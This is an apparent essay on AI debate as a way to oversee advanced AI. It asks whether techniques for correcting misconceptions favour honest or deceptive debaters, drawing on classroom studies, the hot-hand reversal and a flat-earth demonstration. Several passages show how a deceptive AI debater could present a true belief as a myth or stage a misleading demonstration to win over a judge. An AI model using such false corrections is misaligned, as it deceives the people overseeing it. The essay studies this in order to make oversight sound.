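# Do techniques for correcting misconceptions help truthful debaters more than deceptive ones?

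## What would it mean for a persuasion technique to favour the truth?

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks an answer. The system arguing for the true answer is called the honest debater, and its opponent is called the deceptive debater.

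Debate is only useful if honest debaters usually win. A judge who holds a misconception, a false belief that feels obvious and resists correction, will find the lie more natural than the truth. Teachers face the same problem with their pupils, and education researchers have developed techniques for correcting misconceptions. An honest debater could use these techniques on a judge, but a deceptive debater could also use them by presenting something true as the misconception. The techniques favour the truth if they help the honest debater more.

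### Debate and the hope behind it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate to address a limit of training with human ratings. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still watch one and tell whether it was any good, so ratings are enough to train the robot. Ratings are no longer enough when the output is so complicated that the rater would miss a flaw in it. The paper suggested training a second system to point out the flaw, letting the first system answer, and continuing until the dispute reaches a claim simple enough for a human judge to settle.

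Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of each destination's merits, but if both debaters always make their strongest available point, this one line of argument is evidence about all the others they could have taken. Similarly, a beginner who cannot evaluate the moves in a game of Go can still learn which player is stronger by counting the score at the end.

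All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and systems that train by debating each other should learn to be honest. They wrote that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

In their own small test, the judge was an image classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from an honest debater and a liar. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's summary of the work, suggests that accuracy rose because an image probably contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the real digit than for a false one.

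The lies that succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Liars could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, for example. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the pen stroke, so an honest player could not point to the empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. Irving and colleagues suspected that this rule explained the pattern. If they were right, the liar's best opportunities came from a restriction on what evidence the honest side could show.

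Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues unopposed for an assigned answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran consultancy as a conversation in which the consultant tries to persuade the judge and the judge asks questions to find out what is true. They meant it to resemble ordinary training on human feedback, where one system tries to satisfy one rater. The effect of a persuasion technique is also easier to isolate in consultancy than in debate, because no opponent interferes with it.

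### A truth that sounds false

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested 90 undergraduates on 30 puzzles. In the puzzle with the lowest score, a person sitting in a canoe in a swimming pool lifts a rock out of the canoe and puts it into the pool, and the students had to say whether the water level rises or falls. 19% got it right.

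The pool's level falls. While the rock is in the canoe, it makes the canoe push aside water equal to the rock's weight. On the bottom of the pool, the rock pushes aside only its own volume. Suppose the rock weighs 25 kilograms and takes up 10 litres. It displaces 25 litres of water in the canoe and 10 on the bottom, so the pool drops as if 15 litres had been removed.

In a debate, the deceptive debater can say that the level rises because there is now a rock in the water, and most judges will already agree. The honest debater can correctly reply in three sentences, but the reply relies on a fact about floating objects that both debaters know and the judge may not accept. Irving and colleagues raised this problem when they asked whether any argument would work against a false statement that the judge already believes. They noted that people have belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument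 by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe.

Theorists of debate have worried more about the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater produces an argument so tangled that the opponent cannot refute it efficiently. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats this as a major obstacle for the field. In the canoe puzzle, by contrast, a short refutation exists, but the judge may still not believe it.

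There is some evidence that this hurts the honest side. In most of the puzzles that Jones and colleagues used, persuaders did better when they argued for the true answer. The pattern reversed for a few puzzles, including whether the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1. Persuaders had more trouble arguing that it does, which is correct, than arguing that it doesn't. A single puzzle could have as few as ten conversations per side, so this is only weak evidence. In the training experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where AI models learned by debating in front of an AI judge, a debater whose job was to convince the judge of the truth improved only slowly. This suggests that being right doesn't by itself give a debater the skill to convince a judge.

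Teaching research offers three techniques that might.

- **Refutation framing** names the belief, says that it is wrong, and gives an explanation to replace it. An honest debater would tell the judge that many people expect the water to rise because the rock now takes up room in the pool, that this is a mistake, and that the rock was displacing even more water from inside the canoe.
- **A staged prediction failure** gets the judge to commit to an outcome and then shows a different one. The debater asks for a prediction, then points to a toy boat and a stone in a marked tank. The water goes down.
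- **A bridging analogy** starts from a case the judge accepts and moves to the doubtful one through intermediate cases. Imagine a pellet the size of a pea that weighs as much as a person. It would push the canoe deep into the water, while on the bottom of the pool it would take up a pea's worth of space, so here the fall is easy to see. The debater then makes the pellet larger and less dense, one step at a time, until it is an ordinary rock.

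Suppose the judge is one of the 19% who knew that the water falls. The deceptive debater says that people who remember a little physics often expect the level to drop because the canoe floats higher without its load, but that they forget the pool must now hold the entire rock as well as the canoe. This is a false correction, an argument that wrongly presents a true belief as a misconception and offers a falsehood in its place. It has the same parts as the honest refutation, in the same order, and it is right that the canoe floats higher. A judge who cannot work out the displacement can only compare the two explanations.

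### Truth advantage and differential effect

It is easy to confuse two quantities here. The truth advantage is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true claim than for a false one:

truth advantage = success rate for true claims − success rate for false claims

Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage directly. In the last conversation of their first experiment, the language model GPT-4.5 persuaded 76% of participants when its answer was true and 82% when its answer was false. The truth advantage was therefore minus six percentage points, although a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

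A technique's differential effect is the lift it gives the honest side minus the lift it gives the deceptive side. Each lift is a side's figure after the technique is applied minus its figure before, so the differential effect always equals the change in the truth advantage.

Suppose that advisers in a consultancy succeed 60% of the time with true answers and 40% of the time with false ones. After they learn refutation framing, these rates rise to 75% and 55% respectively. The technique works, since it adds 15 points to each rate. But the truth advantage stays at 20 points, so the differential effect is zero.

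The training doesn't make the judge more accurate either. If half of the advisers defend true answers, the judge is right whenever an honest adviser succeeds or a deceptive one fails. Before the training, honest advisers succeeded 60% of the time and deceptive ones failed 60% of the time, so the judge was right (60 + 60) / 2 = 60% of the time. After it, those rates are 75% and 45%, so the judge is still right (75 + 45) / 2 = 60% of the time. The table varies only the deceptive side's success rate with the technique.

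| | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Truth advantage | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 60% |
| Deceptive side gains 15 points | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 60% |
| Deceptive side gains 5 points | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 65% |
| Deceptive side gains 25 points | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 55% |

In the bottom row, honest advisers do much better than before, but the judge is wrong more often. Someone who looked only at the honest advisers' results would conclude that the technique was a success.

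Irving and colleagues had stated the same condition in words. They expected strong debaters to learn to influence a judge's belief bias. They thought this would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise.

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, one side's win is the other's loss, so the two success rates must add up to 100%. An experimenter would therefore need to give the technique to one side at a time and compare the lifts, then measure separately what happens when both sides use it. Comparing lifts in percentage points also ignores where each side started. If the honest side rises from 60% to 75%, its odds of success double, but if the deceptive side rises from 40% to 55%, its odds multiply by only about 1.8. A technique that is neutral in points therefore slightly favours honesty in odds. The problem gets worse near 100%, because an honest adviser who already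 succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. A small difference between the lifts should not carry much weight unless it holds in both points and odds.

It seems possible for a persuasion technique to help one side more than the other. Jones and colleagues compared full conversations with hints that only told participants which answer was supposedly correct. Hints moved people towards true and false answers about equally, while conversations favoured true answers, but only among participants who had been very sure of their initial view. For confident people, then, discussion appears to add more to a true case than to a false one. Because the study tested conversations as a whole, it doesn't show what any particular move within them contributes.

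### What classroom trials leave out

Education researchers have tested techniques for correcting misconceptions mainly on pupils and students, and in nearly all of those trials the teacher was right, since few schools would let a researcher teach children false physics. The trials therefore measure how much the techniques help someone who is teaching the truth, but not how much they help someone who is teaching a falsehood, and the differential effect depends on both.

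In the worked example, a classroom trial would measure only the rise in truthful success from 60% to 75%. Deceptive success started at 40% and could be anywhere from zero to 100% after the training, so the differential effect could lie anywhere from plus 55 to minus 45 points. Even if the technique never lowers deceptive success, the range is still plus 15 to minus 45. A larger trial would estimate the 75% more precisely, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about deceptive success.

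The classroom evidence may show why a technique works, and some of the reasons may be unavailable to liars. If pupils change their minds because they saw the water in the tank go down, a teacher with the wrong answer could not have run the same lesson. But a trial with only true lessons cannot separate the effect of the lesson's form from the effect of its being true. That would require giving the same form false content and measuring how much of the lift remains. Pupils also generally assume that the teacher knows the answer, whereas the judge of a debate knows that one of the two speakers is defending something false, so even the lift from true lessons might be different in a debate.

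### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, which work equally well for either side of a dispute, from asymmetric ones, which favour the side that is right. He was answering journalists who had concluded from Brexit and the election of Donald Trump that facts do not persuade, and who recommended better storytelling. Alexander considered storytelling symmetric because a health institute can make a moving documentary about a smoker who died of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. With such weapons, he wrote, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence." He considered reasoned argument asymmetric because, under good conditions, the side that is right can produce stronger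 evidence.

In these terms, a technique is symmetric if its differential effect is zero, and asymmetric in favour of the truth if the effect is positive. Refutation framing, staged predictions and bridging analogies do not clearly belong in either group. They resemble reasoned argument because they offer explanations and tests, but they are also methods of presentation, as Alexander said documentaries are.

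His case for argument doesn't fully carry over to AI debate, either. He set minimum standards for a productive debate, including that both people want to learn something and that nobody is keeping score. AI debate is scored by design, and each debater aims only to win.

Alexander did not advise giving up symmetric weapons, since the other side will use them anyway. The worked example supports his view. If only the deceptive advisers learn refutation framing, they succeed 55% of the time, compared with 60% for the honest ones, and the truth advantage shrinks from 20 points to 5. A symmetric technique may therefore be worth teaching to honest debaters just to restore their original advantage.

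An asymmetry can also favour falsehood, as in the bottom row of the table. LessWrong's reference page *Asymmetric Weapons* records this warning from the writer Davis Kingsley, and Alexander discussed the possibility in 2019 in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*. If the arguments that are easy to follow mostly support the false answer, a moderate amount of discussion can leave people further from the truth than they began. Short formats make this worse because they leave no room for the harder arguments. The canoe puzzle fits this description, because the case for "up" takes one line and the case for "down" takes a short lesson on floating. Experiments on AI persuasion tend to use short formats. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words a turn, and Jones and colleagues told their model in the first experiment to keep each message within 300 characters.

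## Does calling a belief a myth work when the belief is true?

Refutation framing means naming a belief, rejecting it and replacing it. Education researchers have mostly studied written versions, which they call refutation texts. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives a three-sentence example: Many people believe that the peregrine falcon is on the US government's list of endangered and threatened species. This is not true. The last subspecies came off the list in 1999.

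A liar could write that many people believe the peregrine falcon has come off the endangered species list, that this is not true, and that the government proposed removing it in 1999 but gave up after objections. This passage has the same structure as a truthful correction, and a reader who has never looked at the list cannot tell from the wording which one is false. Researchers have tested truthful corrections many times, but they have tested false ones much less, and usually only one part at a time.

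### Why refutation works

The usual explanation, which Schroeder and Kucera set out using the Knowledge Revision Components framework, rests on two assumptions about memory. The first is that learning something new never erases an old belief from long-term memory. The second is that reading about a topic brings old beliefs about it back to mind, whether or not the reader tries to recall them. After a lesson, the old idea and the new one therefore compete whenever the topic comes up, and people change their minds when the new one wins.

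Refutation helps the new idea by naming the old belief first, so that the belief is still in mind when the reader reaches the explanation and the reader can notice that the two conflict. A reader given only the explanation may miss the conflict. For example, a student can follow a correct lesson on how floating objects displace water and still wrongly say that the water level in a pool rises when someone moves a rock from a canoe to the bottom, because the student never connected the lesson with that belief.

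Schroeder and Kucera also describe an older model of what it takes to change someone's mind. The learner has to become dissatisfied with the old idea and find the new one understandable, plausible and useful for explaining things.

Neither model requires the new idea to be true. A false idea can also be plausible, easy to understand, and in sharp conflict with an old belief. The education researcher Robert Danielson made a similar point in Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation*: "Your mind doesn't discriminate for content." He was explaining why people pick up misconceptions so easily and why these get in the way of learning the correct idea.

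### How much it helps an honest teacher

Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons, with 3,869 learners, between refutation texts and other ways of learning the same material. On average, the refutation groups scored 0.41 standard deviations higher (g = 0.41). If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 66% of the comparison group. This is a decent result for a few extra sentences, since the comparison groups typically read an ordinary text with the same correct information.

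In a larger meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of Refutation Text in Confronting Scientific Misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) collected 294 effect sizes from 76 studies, including 18 unpublished articles, and also found a consistent advantage for refutation. They checked 26 features that might make the advantage larger or smaller, and none did.

Schroeder and Kucera's definition requires a refutation text to end with the correct explanation, so truth could hardly have been one of these features.

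Most studies also test people immediately. In *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (2025), Mason and Geller tested 95 undergraduates on six common science misconceptions, then again after two weeks. Each student read refutation texts about three of the misconceptions and plain texts about the other three. The plain texts were nearly identical to the refutation texts but left out the statement in the first paragraph that named the misconception and rejected it. The table shows how often students endorsed the misconceptions.

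| | Before reading | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Plain text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Endorsement of the misconceptions fell by 26 points among students who read only the explanation, and by 40 points among those whose text also named and rejected the belief. After two weeks the falls were 21 and 32 points. So about two-thirds of the change came from the explanation, and naming and rejecting the belief added the rest. The explanation's share may be somewhat too high, because no group took the tests without reading about the misconceptions, and some students might have changed their answers anyway.

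Mason and Geller also asked students to rate how surprising and confusing the text was. Among students who started with the misconception, each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of giving it up by about 2.9 right after reading and by about 1.9 two weeks later. Confusion made no clear difference. Refutation texts surprised students more than plain texts did, which statistically accounted for part of their advantage.

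If surprise helps people revise their beliefs, a deceptive debater can use it too. People are surprised when they learn that something they believed is wrong, and they would presumably be just as surprised if someone falsely told them so. However, this study did not manipulate surprise directly, so surprise may only be a sign that a student was paying attention.

### Which step needs the truth?

The first step requires people to hold the belief that the speaker names. A deceptive debater can easily meet this requirement, because many people hold true beliefs. Describing the judge's view fairly may even make the debater seem more trustworthy. AI persuaders acknowledge their listener's view more often when they argue for falsehoods.

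The second step, saying that the belief is wrong, requires no evidence. Its force comes from the judge's trust in the speaker, and a debater can count on less trust than a teacher can.

Truth is most likely to matter in the third step. An honest debater's explanation is consistent with the judge's other correct beliefs, while a false one must contain a mistake somewhere. In the canoe puzzle, a judge will find the mistake in the false correction by working out how much water the rock displaces in each place, but probably not by only asking whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

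If this is right, false corrections should work about as well as true ones when they only reject a belief, and less well when they also offer a replacement that the judge can check. Existing experiments mostly test the first part of this prediction.

### Warnings that taint the truth

A false warning can make people discard accurate information. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. In April 2017, researchers tested it online with 434 American adults. Everyone watched a four-minute video of three speeches in Congress and later read a news article about them. Some got an article with accurate details, some got one with 11 of 20 details wrong, and some got a vague summary. Half of each group then saw a warning that some of the article's information was inaccurate. Finally, everyone answered 20 questions about the video.

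People who read the vague summary without a warning got 59% right. The accurate article raised this to 72–76%, depending on the set of questions, but a false warning afterwards lowered it to 68–70%. On the 11 questions about details the researchers had altered, the inaccurate article lowered the score to 46%, and a true warning raised it to 52%.

On those 11 questions, a true warning improved accuracy by 6.0 points and a false one reduced it by 4.9. The true warning's effect was therefore 1.1 points larger, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. This is consistent with a technique that helps honest and deceptive debaters equally, but the study was too small to rule out a fairly large advantage for either side.

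The tainting itself is also uncertain. The researchers tested for it in three ways, and only one gave a clear result. On the nine questions about details that were accurate in both detailed articles, a false warning lowered the scores of readers of the fully accurate article by 8.4 points. The other two estimates were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

The warning contained only a vague version of the second step, without saying which detail was wrong or what was true instead. It seems to have produced doubt more than new false beliefs. People who read the accurate article chose "none of the answers are correct" on about 7% of questions without the warning and 15% with it. In a debate, doubt may be enough to help a deceptive debater, because a judge who has to choose between two answers and loses confidence in the true one becomes easier to win over to the other.

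### Politicians who call true stories false

The liar's dividend is the benefit politicians get from calling accurate reports about themselves fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants either read about or watched a video of something embarrassing that one of four real politicians had said. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or an invented response that dismissed the story as misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

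Both versions worked against written reports. Across the experiments, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false claim of misinformation. Support rose even among people who backed the other party.

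People can support a politician without believing the denial, and the evidence about belief is mixed. Three experiments that asked fairly vaguely whether people believed the story found no clear effect. The fifth experiment asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response, 44% agreed, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two false claims. A drop of eight or nine points is substantial for one short statement with no evidence behind it, but it comes from a single experiment.

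The word "misinformation" may not have added much. In the remaining experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared a politician's claim of misinformation with an ordinary denial and an apology. The claim of misinformation earned more support than the apology. It also earned slightly more than the ordinary denial, but that difference could easily have been chance. Perhaps people respond to the denial itself, however the politician phrases it.

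The false claims were much less effective against video. In three of four comparisons they had no clear effect on support, and in the fourth the effect was 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues had expected video to be harder to dismiss because people find it more credible. The results fit the idea that a false rejection is less persuasive when people have seen the evidence themselves. However, the wording also differed, because the politician had to claim that the video was a deepfake, a realistic fake video. That may be harder to believe than a simple statement that a written story is false.

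Unlike classroom trials, these experiments measure how well a correction works when it is false. But every embarrassing quotation was real, so participants never saw a politician truthfully deny a fabricated one. The experiments therefore show that false denials can work, but not whether true ones work better.

### When honest corrections reduce belief in facts

Honest warnings can also help deceivers by accident. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw social media posts containing a fact-check, advice on judging the news, or news coverage about misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of each, one modelled on existing practice and one they hoped would have fewer side effects. Participants then rated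 the accuracy of several true and false claims.

The American results appear below as estimated changes in belief compared with a control group. A dash means that there was no clear change.

| What people saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check focused on the claim itself | −0.37 | – |
| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | – |
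| Tips for spotting biased news | – | −0.10 |
| News about misinformation, with context on how limited it is | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| News about misinformation, without that context | −0.14 | −0.13 |

Most of the interventions made people more sceptical of true claims as well as false ones. Only the two kinds of fact-check clearly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The results in Poland were broadly similar. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

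Specific corrections seem to be more selective than general warnings. News coverage about misinformation gives people a reason to distrust everything they read, while a fact-check gives them a reason to distrust one claim. An honest debater should therefore probably avoid telling a judge that intuitions about the topic are generally unreliable, since some of those intuitions will support the honest side. But all of the fact-checks were accurate, so Hoes and colleagues didn't test whether an equally specific false fact-check would work as well against a true claim.

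A week later, both the good and the bad effects had disappeared among the American participants. Most of the effect of Mason and Geller's texts lasted two weeks. The two studies used very different materials, but people may forget a warning sooner than an explanation of why they were wrong.

### A false correction that lasted thirty years

None of these experiments gave people a complete false correction, one that names a belief, rejects it and offers a detailed replacement. But researchers produced one by accident, and most of their field accepted it.

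Basketball players and fans have long believed in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots in a row is more likely to make the next one. In 1985, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky published a paper arguing that this was an illusion. They named the belief, presented statistics against it and explained why people hold it anyway. Random sequences contain more streaks than people expect, so fans see a streak and conclude that something is causing it.

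Their most important test used 26 college players, most of whom took 100 shots each from a distance where they were expected to make about half. The researchers compared each player's success rate after three hits in a row with their rate after three misses in a row. On average, players scored 49% of the time after three hits and 45% after three misses. This difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the researchers concluded that a player's shots behave much like coin flips.

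Belief in the hot hand became a standard example of human irrationality. According to The Conversation's *Momentum isn’t magic*, the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman called the hot hand "a massive and widespread cognitive illusion," and the NCAA, which runs American college sport, said on its website that the hot hand does not exist. Professional players and coaches kept believing in it, which seemed to show how hard the illusion was to correct.

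Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the 1985 paper's method. The paper assumed that if shots are like coin flips, a player's success rate after a run of hits should on average equal the rate after a run of misses. This assumption is intuitive but wrong, and three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why.

Suppose someone flips a coin three times and, whenever a head comes up, writes down the result of the next flip. They then work out what share of the written results are heads. There are eight possible sequences, all equally likely.

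| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

In the first two sequences nothing follows a head, so there is no share to calculate. The average over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 2.5 / 6 = 5/12

or about 42%. Most people would expect 50%.

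The coin is fair, and four of the eight results written down in the table are heads. The bias comes from calculating a share for each sequence and then giving every sequence equal weight. HHH contributes two heads and HTT contributes only one tail, but both sequences count equally in the average. Heads that follow heads tend to be bunched in the same sequences, so this average undercounts them.

The 1985 paper averaged the same way, treating each player's shots as one sequence. The bias shrinks as sequences get longer but grows when the researcher looks at longer streaks. It is still large with 100 shots and streaks of three. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated that a player who always has a 50% chance of scoring should appear to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The players in 1985 did slightly better after hits, so the difference was well above what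 coin flips would produce.

Miller and Sanjurjo then corrected the figure for each player separately. The average difference rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7, and 19 of the 25 players with usable data shot better after hits. For comparison, the gap between the median and the best three-point shooter in the NBA was 12 percentage points in the 2015–16 season. Miller and Sanjurjo got a similar result when they compared each player's record with random reshufflings of the same hits and misses, a method that avoids the bias because every reshuffling contains it too.

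A close replication of the 1985 experiment had seemed to support the original conclusion. Its players took only 40 shots each, which made the bias much larger, about 20 points. Correcting for this bias changed the average difference from minus 2 points to about plus 18. The replication had not exposed the problem because it repeated the original experiment's mistake.

### What the coin flips settle

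Gilovich and colleagues were sincere, so their success shows that a wrong correction can persuade people even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Part of their replacement explanation was true. In *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepts that people see streaks in random sequences and that fans greatly overestimate the hot hand. Both findings make it easier to believe that there is no hot hand, although neither implies it. A deceptive debater could likewise use accurate facts about human error to make a false correction more believable.

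The coin table has an unusual advantage as a reply because anyone can write down the eight sequences and check the arithmetic in a few minutes without trusting Miller and Sanjurjo. This makes it a verifiable demonstration, meaning a test whose result the judge can see directly and that would come out differently if the claim were false. The result also sounds false, even though it is true. When Miller and Sanjurjo surveyed students and talked to other researchers, nearly everyone expected the average to be one half, often with great confidence.

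Someone dishonest could profit from that confidence. Miller and Sanjurjo describe a $5 lottery ticket based on four coin flips, with results written down as before. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the results are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If there is a tie or nothing to write down, the flips start again. The ticket is worth only $4, because 4 of the 10 deciding sequences win and 6 lose, but it looks like a fair bet. Buyers who rely on intuition will keep losing money unless they list the sequences and see the problem.

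The table proves that the method was biased. Whether basketball players have hot hands is a separate question that depends on shooting data and more complicated statistics. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept that the bias exists but are more cautious about the 1985 data. After allowing for the number of players tested, they found consistent evidence of streaks for only one of the 26, who made 16 shots in a row immediately after missing 15 out of 18. They also calculated that the experiments were too small to detect streaks of a realistic size, so the lack of evidence for the other players doesn't show that they had no hot hand.

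Miller and Sanjurjo acknowledged part of this problem in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2024), writing that the reversal had relied largely on one statistic and on data too limited for testing individual players. They then tested data from four controlled shooting experiments. It now seems clear that shooting is not random for every player all of the time, so the flat claim that the hot hand is a myth was wrong. It is still unknown how common the hot hand is and how much fans exaggerate it.

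This is somewhat encouraging for debate. A short calculation reopened a question that most experts considered settled, and the people it contradicted could check it themselves. But the mistake survived for three decades among researchers who were trained in statistics and had good reason to look for it. An honest debater has to find a calculation like the coin table during the debate and then persuade the judge that it matters.

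Sometimes people can't check a claim at home. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization tweeted, under the label "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spreads mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air. The case against this claim had to come from studies of outbreaks and of how particles move through the air. In 2021 the organization changed its public guidance to say that the virus can spread through the air, particularly in crowded or badly ventilated rooms. Schroeder and Kucera later noted that the organization's web pages about COVID myths used plain factual text, and suggested that refutation might teach people better. If it does, using it for this message would have spread the mistake more effectively.

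## Can a failed prediction be staged to support a falsehood?

When a speaker refutes a belief, people have to take the speaker's word that they are wrong. A staged prediction failure seems to avoid this, because people see for themselves that what they expected did not happen. Teachers usually do it in three steps, called predict, observe, explain. The teacher asks the class what will happen, runs the demonstration, and then explains the result.

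A pupil who writes down "up" for the canoe puzzle and then watches the water level in a tank go down can't dismiss the result just by doubting the teacher, or claim to have expected it all along.

But the teacher chose the tank and supplies the explanation. Samuel Rowbotham, a nineteenth-century English lecturer, used a failed prediction to convince people that the Earth is flat, and he may have reported exactly what he saw.

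### What a prediction adds for an honest teacher

Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004), in *Classroom Demonstrations*, tested whether predicting the outcome of a demonstration helps students learn from it. Their study used seven demonstrations over a semester in a Harvard physics course for premedical students. In one, two balls raced along tracks with the same start and finish, but one track dipped in the middle. Some small groups of students only watched and heard the explanation, some wrote down a prediction first, some made a prediction and also discussed the result with classmates, and some did not see the demonstration. The groups swapped roles each week. At the end of the semester, 122 students took a test that described the same situations and asked what would happen and why.

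| | Correct outcome | Correct explanation | Class time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 61% | 22% | – |
| Watched | 70% | 24% | 11 minutes |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% | 13 minutes |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% | 21 minutes |

Crouch and colleagues compared each group with students who saw no demonstration. Students who only watched could explain the physics hardly any better than that group, while those who predicted first, which took only two extra minutes, did clearly better. But the gap between predicting and only watching was 6 or 7 points, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so it could be due to chance. The study is stronger evidence that a demonstration with a prediction teaches something than that the prediction is responsible.

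Only 26% of predictions were correct when students chose from a list of possible outcomes. Even after seeing the right answer and hearing the reason for it, fewer than a third of students could fully explain the result at the end of the semester. A deceiver could exploit this, because people who have seen a surprising result and don't know what caused it depend on the speaker to tell them.

People sometimes don't see the result correctly. In *Role of physics lecture demonstrations in conceptual learning* (2013), Miller, Lasry and colleagues asked students at two large universities what they had seen in lecture demonstrations, right afterwards and several weeks later. About one in five observations contradicted what had happened. *Classroom demonstrations* (2023) reports that many students also change what they remember to fit their ideas about the physics. Miller and colleagues found that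 students were roughly 20% more likely to observe correctly if they had made a prediction, even a wrong one. Students who understood the physics beforehand also observed more accurately, and learning the concept depended on having seen the outcome correctly.

An honest demonstration can therefore fail because the judge's misconception changes what the judge sees. A judge who holds a true belief and understands the reasons for it should be harder to fool. But people hold many true beliefs without understanding them well. Most people know that the Earth is round, for example, but few could say how much of a distant boat its curvature should hide.

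### The boat that should have disappeared

Rowbotham, who wrote under the name Parallax, took a telescope in 1838 to the Old Bedford River, a straight, almost still drainage canal in the fens of eastern England. In *Zetetic Astronomy*, he describes standing in the water with his eye about 8 inches above the surface and watching a boat travel to a bridge six miles away. The top of its flag was 5 feet above the water. He wrote that he could see the boat and flag the whole way, and argued that on a round Earth both should have disappeared.

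His arithmetic used a surveyor's rule for how far the surface of a round Earth falls below a level line:

drop in inches ≈ 8 × (distance in miles)²

With his eye 8 inches above the water, his line of sight would just touch the surface one mile away. The bridge was five miles beyond that point, so the water there should have been 8 × 5² = 200 inches, or 16 feet 8 inches, below his line of sight. The top of the flag was 5 feet above the water, so it should have been 11 feet 8 inches too low to see.

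The arithmetic is right, and without an atmosphere a round Earth would have hidden the boat. The demonstration also has what a teacher would want in a failed prediction, because people who believe the Earth is round commit to a definite number and the result misses it by a wide margin. A liar could have used the same demonstration, whether or not Rowbotham believed his own conclusion.

### What the prediction left out

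Light bends towards denser air. Air is usually denser near the ground, so light travelling just above the surface curves slightly downwards and brings objects into view from beyond the horizon. *Horizon synthesis for archaeo-astronomical purposes* (2011) gives a formula for this effect, called refraction. In typical conditions, refraction cancels about one-seventh of the drop caused by the Earth's curvature. That would not have been enough to explain what Rowbotham saw, since the top of the flag would still have been nearly 9 feet too low to be visible.

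Refraction becomes much stronger in an inversion, when the air gets warmer with height. According to the same formula, if the air warms by a little over a tenth of a degree Celsius per metre, light curves as much as the Earth does and the water looks flat. Between Rowbotham's eye and the top of the flag, that is a difference of less than a fifth of a degree. About half as much warming would have made the tip of the flag visible.

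*Curving the Trajectory of Light in Refraction Index Gradients* (2025) explains that inversions often form over water, which exchanges heat with the air more slowly than land does. Some inversions are so strong that light bends more sharply than the Earth's surface curves and stays trapped near the ground, an effect the *Atmospheric Optics Glossary* calls a duct. Rowbotham reported no air temperatures, so nobody can calculate how far the light bent in 1838, but refraction is still by far the best explanation for what he saw.

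He repeated the test in April 1870 with a telescope 18 inches above the water. In his 1870 pamphlet *Experimental Proofs, Etc*, he called the conditions extremely favourable because the air was "exceedingly still and clear" and the water was as smooth as a mirror. The still air also favoured refraction, because wind would have mixed the layers of warmer and cooler air.

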